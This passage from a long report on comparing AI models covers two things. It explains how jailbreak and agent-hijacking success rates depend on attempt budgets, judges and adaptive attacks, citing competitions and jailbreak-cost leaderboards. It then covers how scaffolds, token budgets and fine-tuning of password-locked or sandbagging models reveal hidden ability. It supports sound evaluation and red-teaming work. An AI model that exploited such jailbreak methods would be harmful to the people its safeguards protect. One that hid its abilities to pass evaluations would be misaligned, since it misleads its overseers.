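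Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful. By the same formula as before, a system that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 tries each. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, unaltered. A check that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. A language model judge, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 25, or 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and informally put the figure at roughly 42%. The language model judge had counted no successes on a single try, so the rise with repetition looks real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

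### Reporting a curve

Rankings can change with the attack budget, so testers need to report success rates at a range of budgets. Many published results cover only one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, ranks 54 models by the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, it listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemistry misuse.

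These figures measure success on a single attempt, but they don't determine the outcome of a longer attack. If every goal had the same 1.4% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 independent tries would raise the success rate to about 51%. If a few goals always succeeded and the rest never did, it would stay at 1.4%. For Gemini 4 Neon, the same two assumptions give about 95% and 5.7%. Depending on how success is spread across goals for each model, GPT-6.2 Astra could look much better than Gemini 4 Neon or much worse after a longer attack.

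Drawing a curve need not cost more than measuring its last point. A tester who runs 100 tries on every goal and records each outcome can work out the result for any smaller budget. If c of n tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of those tries includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A goal with 3 successes in 100 tries would have about a 27% chance of falling within 10 tries. Averaging over goals gives one point on the curve. This works only if the tries are interchangeable, and in an attack where each attempt learns from the last one they are not. It also requires testers to keep the outcome of every try. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

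Going beyond the budget actually tested takes an assumption. Feng and colleagues assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals that still resist then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of tries N grows, where α describes how many goals have a p close to zero. With more such goals, α is smaller and the curve climbs more slowly. If n tries per goal gave a success rate of R(n), the predicted rate at N tries is

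1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if attacks achieved 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% at 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on two models with three attack methods and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 tries, based on results from 100, missed the true rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, using each goal's observed success rate as its p, missed by 12 points. It treats every goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible, which is usually wrong (a later section explains how to interpret a result of zero).

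The formula can instead overestimate attack success, because it implies that attackers eventually achieve every goal. System B in the worked example always blocks half of the goals, perhaps because a filter catches them, and no beta distribution can represent that. Extrapolation is useful for planning a test, but testers should run the attacks at the larger budget before publishing a ranking that depends on it.

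The threat model determines how far the curve should extend. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some providers try to detect and ban malicious users. If a provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker needs ten accounts to make a hundred tries. But an attacker who hides instructions on a public web page may get thousands of tries, one each time someone's agent visits the page.

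### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The formula treats every try alike, but a human attacker learns from earlier tries. In a fixed attack, testers write the prompts in advance and don't change them. In an adaptive attack, they revise their approach based on how a system responds. Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they give every system the same inputs. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a ranking based partly on a test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques".

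A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers respond to it. CAISI tested the October 2024 update of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public test of resistance to hijacking. The update resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then red-teamed this model, developing new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and measuring them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not used in development.

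Both numbers are correct, the first for an attacker who copies known attacks and the second for a skilled team that has studied the model. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other can mislead. If CAISI had compared the 81% with an older model's score on the known attacks, the update could have looked less secure than the older model, although it was clearly better on the attacks that both versions had faced.

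Public attacks have a further bias, because providers read the same forums and papers as attackers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to work less well, since providers patch exact attacks that have circulated widely, so they adapted the ideas behind such prompts. A provider that has blocked fifty famous prompts will do well on a test made of those prompts, even if small changes would get past its defences. The score is evidence that the patches protect against people who only copy and paste, but it is weak evidence of protection against anyone more persistent.

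Adaptive attacks avoid this problem but again raise the question of equal effort. A team that gets a lucky idea early may report a much worse score for one system than for another.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Inviting the public is one way to get adaptive attacks on many systems. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. NIST, the UK institute and several AI developers took part in the research. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final message.

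Participants broke every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most attack success rates are instead the share of goals achieved. By that measure, the rate was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5, which participants broke in 13 of 37 scenarios, and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they broke in all 37.

Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. That happened in only 35%, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. This suggests that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies across scenarios, although part of the gap probably arose because participants didn't give every scenario equal attention.

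People could choose which models to attack, so effort was not equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, over 60% more than Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names and shuffling the models for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. The ranking also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the models rather than the attention they received, which seems fair for the large gaps. They also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so small gaps may depend on which models those people chose.

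The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference probably doesn't explain Gemini's poor result, because in a later test of another model, Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, so every model faced the same fixed set instead of adaptive attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL now did worst, at 53%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

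How well attacks transferred between models depended heavily on which model they had first broken. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked against Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points to the same asymmetry and argues that tests must keep adapting. Someone who built a fixed set of attacks by attacking only Qwen3 VL would conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was invulnerable, although participants broke it in 13 scenarios.

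A recurring competition can keep the attacks current. Gray Swan, which hosted this one, ran further rounds until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Scores from different rounds will not be directly comparable, because the organisers plan new scenarios each time and attackers will have learned from earlier rounds.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published a ranking that gave a price for breaking each system. Timm and colleagues tested four models through the services their developers sell: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test covered both model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model, and any system-level safeguards, which are filters or monitors that the provider runs around it. When the researchers sent harmful requests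 with no jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one before the model wrote anything.

The attacks came from a collection of 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer composed 500 more by hand. Each of the four models received all 1,500 combinations. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber), with 72 requests in each.

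Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the variants in three stages. They first tested each variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, with the same threshold. Variants that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests, and the researchers counted a variant as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75%.

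| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding one, by domain, excluding biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
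| Longest output allowed, in tokens | 30,000 | 8,192 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Reasoning level in the first stage | High | High | Medium | Medium |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the cost of jailbreaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. Those two numbers measure different things. The $58 is the money spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure, $14,200, comes from a model on which the search found nothing. It is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

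The technical report also uses the method behind the bound to estimate costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method assumes an attacker who tries variants in random order, screens each one cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that works. Under these assumptions, breaking the two stronger models would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is still very large, but "over a hundredfold" holds for only some comparisons.

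The choice of method also affects which domain looks weakest. In the announcement, cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the stop-at-first-success method, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, the most of the four domains where the random search found any. A likely reason is that the simple average counts near-duplicates as separate finds, while the other method discounts them. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so its results there can't be used to rank them.

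The attacker's skill mattered more than the number of variants. About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 2% and 46%. Grok 4.5 therefore looked 3.5 times as exposed as Gemini 3.1 Pro under random search, but only 1.7 times as exposed under expert attack. The models' ranking did not change, and the expert's variants did best on the same models and domains as the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any particular model, so a more determined attacker could presumably have found more jailbreaks.

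The announcement says the four models faced "identical conditions", but the last two rows of the table show differences. A low output limit can cut off a harmful answer before it becomes useful, which would make Gemini 3.1 Pro look safer. Timm and colleagues saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases. They also say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made the two strongest models easier to break in the first stage. Both differences bias the results against the published ranking, so correcting them would be more likely to widen the gap than to close it.

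Leaving out adaptive attacks is more serious. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that searches against a live system and adjusts to its responses, because running such a search for every variant and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore favours Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the true gap could be much smaller than the published one. It is less likely to have changed which pair ranked higher, because an adaptive attacker could still use the cheap fixed attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order would reverse only if adaptive methods could break one of the stronger models for a few hundred dollars.

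The automated grader's errors add further uncertainty. When people checked 600 of its decisions, they found it had missed about 23% of the real successes against Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok, and 25% of those against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample contained no real successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the grader's miss rate against them is unknown. It could have missed one or two universal jailbreaks there, but it would have had to miss a great many successes to overlook dozens.

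The leaderboard gives good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easier to break with cheap, fixed attacks in July 2026 than the other two models. It doesn't show which of those two was stronger, because both have the same lower bound. FAR.AI describes the results as a floor and says a model with no known universal jailbreak is not certified secure.

### Dollars and expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the same kind of resistance by how long experts take to jailbreak a system. Its best-known figure is a rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's red team, gives two more comparisons. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference. For one model, requests about biological misuse took about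 five hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes, a thirtyfold difference. A claim that one system is harder to jailbreak than another therefore has to name the type of misuse.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and on luck, and the institute's headline comparison uses only one time for each system. A team that has spent two years breaking safeguards will also break the next system's faster than it would have at the start, so later systems look weaker than they should compared with earlier ones. Using a public attack saves time too, and the 10-minute figure leaves out the work of finding the public attack it relied on.

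Expert time does have the advantage of covering adaptive attacks, including the thinking between attempts. The institute also counted a jailbreak as successful only if it extracted information nearly as accurate as what an unprotected model of similar ability would give, whereas FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct.

A budget set in dollars is easier to reproduce. FAR.AI's figures come from thousands of automated attempts, which another team with the same toolkit could repeat. But the figures cover only the cost of using the models, not the labour of assembling 67 building blocks and writing the software to combine them. FAR.AI therefore says the figures assume an attacker who already has its tools.

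A dollar figure also depends on what the provider charges. Suppose two systems each take 1,000 attempts to break, at 1 cent per attempt for one and 10 cents for the other. The first would cost $10 to break and the second $100, although they are equally hard to break. If the second provider cut its prices by 90%, its system would appear a tenth as secure, although its safeguards had not changed. Reporting the number of attempts next to the cost removes this ambiguity.

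Assumptions about the attacker matter at least as much as the choice of unit. If FAR.AI's attacker skipped the cheap screening step and tested every variant in full, the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5's chemistry safeguards would rise from $102 to $719. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the cost estimates.

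Hours and dollars are not interchangeable measures of attack effort. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs about $1,050, far below the $14,200 lower bound for random search. The gap shows that a lower bound on the cost of random search is not a lower bound on what a skilled attacker would spend. It does not show that either organisation is wrong, because the UK institute and FAR.AI tested different systems, at different times and with different definitions of success. A buyer worried about automated misuse by amateurs should look at the dollar figures, and one worried about a determined expert should look at the hours. A fair comparison on either measure would require testers to state how many attempts, hours and dollars went into each system, including the ones they failed to break.

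## Setting scaffolds, prompts and token budgets in capability comparisons

In a capability comparison, evaluators put their effort into deciding how to word the task, which tools to supply, how long the model may work and whether to train it further. Any of these choices can raise a score, and most raise some models' scores more than others'.

### How much elicitation has added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, typically cost less than 1% as much as the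 original training. The paper reported no new experiments, and the techniques helped on different tasks, so the gains can't simply be multiplied together. Still, an evaluator who leaves out a technique equivalent to five times the compute is in effect testing a model trained with a fifth as much.

In a well-known case from 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, worked on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta on which language models had done poorly. In Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024) tried to get models to work as systematically as a human security researcher. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that success rose from 5% to 100% on one group of Meta's tests and from 24% to 76% on another, and they describe the changes to the agent as straightforward.

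The models in both studies are old, but large gaps have continued to appear. Petrov and Volkov also cite a set of hacking exercises on which GPT-4o's published success rate was up to 40%, but reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more cyber capability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

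One response is to invite outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. For the first, the organisers chose 20 challenges and expected AI to solve about half of them. Four of the seven agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14 each.

Development time predicted these results poorly. Of the teams that solved 19 challenges, one had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17 hours. The challenges may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the two agents. A competition doesn't equalize effort between models, because entrants who choose their own model will probably favour the ones they already know. It is better suited to finding out how far one model's published score falls below what the model can do.

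### Prompt and answer format

A better prompt helps when a model has the ability but misunderstands what the tester wants, and helps less when the model would have planned and checked its work anyway. That probably explains why, in the study by Aali and colleagues, better prompts helped a small open-weight model much more than a model that reasons before answering.

Answer format affects scores because automatic graders often require an exact string. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher read transcripts of tasks on which the two commercial scaffolds had done unexpectedly badly. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored those runs. Without that check, the grading errors would have looked like a weakness in the agents.

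These faults affect models unequally because models behave differently. In METR's runs, GPT-5 sometimes ended its work with a message offering to do more if asked, though there was no user to reply. A model that does this may stop to wait for a reply partway through a task that another model would finish.

### Tools

Tools let a model do things it can't do by writing text alone, such as running code or looking up a web page. How much they help depends on what the tasks require and on whether the model has learned to use that kind of tool.

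About two thirds of the 62 challenges in Palisade's second competition required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its own agents to do. In the first competition, its agent based on Claude Code and a rival called CAI had each solved 19 of 20 challenges. In the second, Palisade's agent solved 5 and CAI solved 20. The new challenges were also harder, since CAI's success rate fell from 95% to 32%, but much of the gap between the two agents is probably because Palisade's was not designed to interact with other machines.

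Giving every model the same tools can take more work for some models than for others. When Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the evaluation software blocked Gemini from combining Google's search with other tools. Google had already lifted that restriction, so Starace patched the software. An evaluator who left it unpatched would have tested Gemini without search and the other models with it.

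### Scaffold

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and acts again. More elaborate scaffolds divide the work. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. This structure can raise scores by catching mistakes before they affect later steps, but it uses more of the token budget at each step.

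The 28-point scaffold effect mentioned at the start of the report came from Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's harder questions. Excluding runs lost to a software fault, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that had separate planning, acting and rating roles. GPT-5.5's scores on those questions varied by only 6 points across three scaffolds. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than any other model did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

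A structured scaffold can also lower a model's score. In completed runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 53% of the harder questions with the three-role scaffold, 32% with ReAct and 25% with a scaffold that wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Starace could not establish why the models responded so differently. On average, agents in the two structured scaffolds made fewer than half as many tool calls as agents in ReAct, and they recovered more often when a tool call failed.

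Developers tune their scaffolds to their own models, but METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon when it compared two of these scaffolds with alternatives. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%.

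That conflicts with the report, cited earlier, that Opus 4.5 gained nearly ten points on software tasks by moving to Claude Code. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking in as the agent works, whereas its own tests run with nobody present. An evaluator therefore has to try the developer's scaffold on the tasks at hand before assuming it is the best scaffold for the model.

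### Attempts per task

Extra attempts raise capability scores for the same mathematical reason they raise attack success rates. Evaluators can run the model several times and count a task as solved if any run succeeds, or let the model submit several answers within one run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in one ReAct-style scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. The scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other.

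McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit raised average scores on every benchmark, by between 6 points on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run tests, but nobody answering a hard factual question can have each guess marked. The researchers also gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

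They then held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Newer models generally gained less. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, although that result rests on just 12 problems. Using many short attempts instead of a single long one therefore tends to narrow the gap between an old model and a new one.

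### Token budget

Agents use tokens to explore, run tools and fix mistakes, so a low token limit can stop a run that would have succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the largest token budget usually used in published tests with scores at a higher budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
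| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The margins in the first two rows are almost as big as the gains, so the extra tokens helped some models much more than others, and that variation matters more for a comparison than the average gain.

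Larger token budgets substantially improve performance on cybersecurity tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the main expense is repeating them over many tasks.

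Some models gain more than others when the token budget doubles, so a larger budget can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A scores 40 at 1 million tokens and gains 1 point with each doubling, while model B scores 34 and gains 3. After three doublings, at 8 million tokens, both score 43. After six, at 64 million, B leads by 52 to 46.

Newer models tend to gain more from a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend in task length across models released over the past year about 60% steeper. Tests with a low limit therefore understate how far new models have moved ahead of old ones.

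A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Across software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger would let agents complete tasks 20 to 72 times longer. The measured increase in task length was sevenfold, which suggests that models also fail long tasks for other reasons.

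Irregular suggests choosing a budget limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra spending goes to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a sensible limit for estimating what a cost-conscious user would get, but it can be too low for a claim about what the model can do at all, because the model may solve the hardest tasks only with a larger budget. The lowest point may also differ between two models, so it is safer to follow McFadyen and colleagues' advice and compare models at the same budgets across a wide range.

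### Reasoning setting

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that more reasoning generally improves scores but costs more, and that the improvement is especially large in areas such as advanced mathematics. If an evaluator reduces the amount of reasoning, the score is likely to fall further for a model that has learned to work problems out in its reasoning than for one that hasn't.

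Researchers have handled the reasoning setting differently. Starace had planned to leave reasoning on, but turned it off for every model because its cost grew unpredictably across providers in pilot runs. All the models were treated the same, but some may have been handicapped more than others. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked there in earlier results.

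That peak suggests that more isn't always better. For a capability claim, evaluators can try each model's available levels on practice tasks, use the best one for the final test, and report that level and the number of tokens the model used.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can reveal abilities that the evaluator's prompts don't, but it can also teach the model new ones. Password-locked models, which have an ability but show it only when given a password, help researchers tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it.

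In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On code and mathematics problems, training on a single good worked solution often recovered most of it. One example could hardly have taught a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

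Training a model to show its hidden ability on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. When a weaker model wrote the examples, the trained model outperformed it but never reached its own full hidden ability, regardless of the number of examples.

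*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, compared fine-tuning with less resource-intensive methods. The researchers tested password-locked models and a more resistant kind they built, in which training disrupted the model's internal representations whenever the password was absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant model, probably because a prompt only has to change one letter in a multiple-choice answer, whereas a working program requires hundreds of correct tokens in a row. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

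*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that training a model on one correct demonstration recovered hidden performance, whereas prompting was unreliable. The same training sometimes raised ordinary models' scores too.

In all these models, someone had deliberately hidden abilities, and hidden abilities of this kind may be easier to recover than ones that are hard to reach for other reasons. Redwood Research lists several ways training on human demonstrations could still fall short. For example, a model might do better with strategies no human would use, or need more demonstrations than anyone has. The same demonstrations can also suit one model better than another, and evaluators often can't fine-tune closed models at all (see the next section).

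### One common scaffold or the best for each model

An evaluator also has to decide whether to run both models in the same set-up or give each the set-up that suits it best. This matters most for the scaffold, because its effects are large and hard to predict.

Using the same scaffold for every model is cheaper and gives the evaluator fewer chances to favour one side. AISI runs its cyber time-horizon tests with a simple scaffold and a 2.5-million-token limit. It acknowledges that both understate what models can do, but they let it compare figures across models. Some evidence suggests that rankings depend little on the scaffold. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scaffold changes made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable.

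Comparisons should arguably use each model's best scaffold, because people who want results from a model will not keep using a scaffold that limits its performance. METR leans toward this approach. It has measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and its preliminary tests suggest that each model performs better in the scaffold METR used for it. But the comparison is unequal again if an evaluator tries five scaffolds on one model and two on another.

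Starace's results show how much the decision can matter. The table gives the share of the harder GAIA questions that each of three models answered correctly, counting only completed runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute | Best of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
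| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 84.9% |

The leading model depends on the scaffold. When all the models use ReAct, GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 20 points. When each model uses its best scaffold, Gemini leads, Opus is second and GPT-5.5 is last, but less than 4 points separate them. With 86 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance. The results suggest that GPT-5.5 was clearly better than Opus in ReAct and that the three models were about equal in their best scaffolds.

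The ReAct scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the scores in its column reflect the tools as well as the loop. Opus lost about a fifth of its runs in the other two scaffolds, mostly to a fault in how Anthropic's service and its software exchanged data. If those runs count as failures, Opus's best score drops to 69.8% and Opus ranks last in both comparisons. Whether or not they count as failures, GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct and Gemini leads when each model uses its best scaffold.

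Evaluators should therefore report both comparisons, along with how many scaffolds they tried for each model. They should choose each model's best scaffold using practice tasks that don't count toward the final score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, and the model with more tries will benefit more from that luck.

### A tuning procedure for two models

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to elicit a single model's capabilities, and evaluators can adapt them to a comparison. METR presents them as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them when it wrote them. The UK AI Security Institute has a checklist that covers much of the same material, and it treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as still-evolving norms.

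The evaluator first divides the tasks into sets. The International Network recommends three: 2 to 5 tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they would leave too few tasks in the final set for a reliable comparison. With 100 tasks, the final set might hold 25, and the score of a model that solved half of them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. An evaluator who wants to rank two similar models should reserve far more tasks for the final score, even if that means tuning on fewer.

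The evaluator then runs pilots of both models in a plain set-up to get a baseline for measuring what tuning adds, and to check that the tools work and the logs record everything. The evaluator can also compare the pilot scores with the developer's published ones. If the pilot scores are much lower, the provider may be serving a degraded version of the model.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the causes. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and a model giving up with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. METR's third category is trade-offs, where a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, telling a model to check every step prevents errors but can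 use up its budget.

The evaluator should fix spurious failures in both models before tuning either one. In each round of tuning, the evaluator reads the failures, changes the set-up and reruns the tuning tasks. Both models should get the same number of rounds, and the evaluator should try every improvement found for one model on the other. This is an easy way to keep a model from gaining an advantage because the evaluator knows it better. In its checklist, AISI asks staff to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, which lets a reviewer see whether one model had more ideas tried on it.

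METR's stopping rule requires the evaluator to have dealt with every spurious failure. The evaluator must also have addressed either all the major causes of failure, or the five most important ones, with new kinds of failure appearing once those five are fixed. In a comparison, tuning continues until both models meet the rule. If the money runs out first, the report should give the gain from each model's last round of tuning.

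The final run uses the held-out tasks, with all settings frozen. Even at this stage, METR allows evaluators to repair spurious failures by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, or by counting the run as a success. This is reasonable when testing one model, but in a comparison it could let the evaluator favour one model over another. Starace's stricter rule was to rerun attempts that crashed but never those that gave a wrong answer. If the evaluator allows other repairs, someone who doesn't know which model produced each transcript should decide which to make.

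The method also needs testing. METR suggests applying it to a model whose abilities are well known, or to a password-locked model, which serves as a positive control. If the procedure can't recover a known ability, a low score on either of the new models is weak evidence that the model lacks that ability.

### Signs that a model can do more

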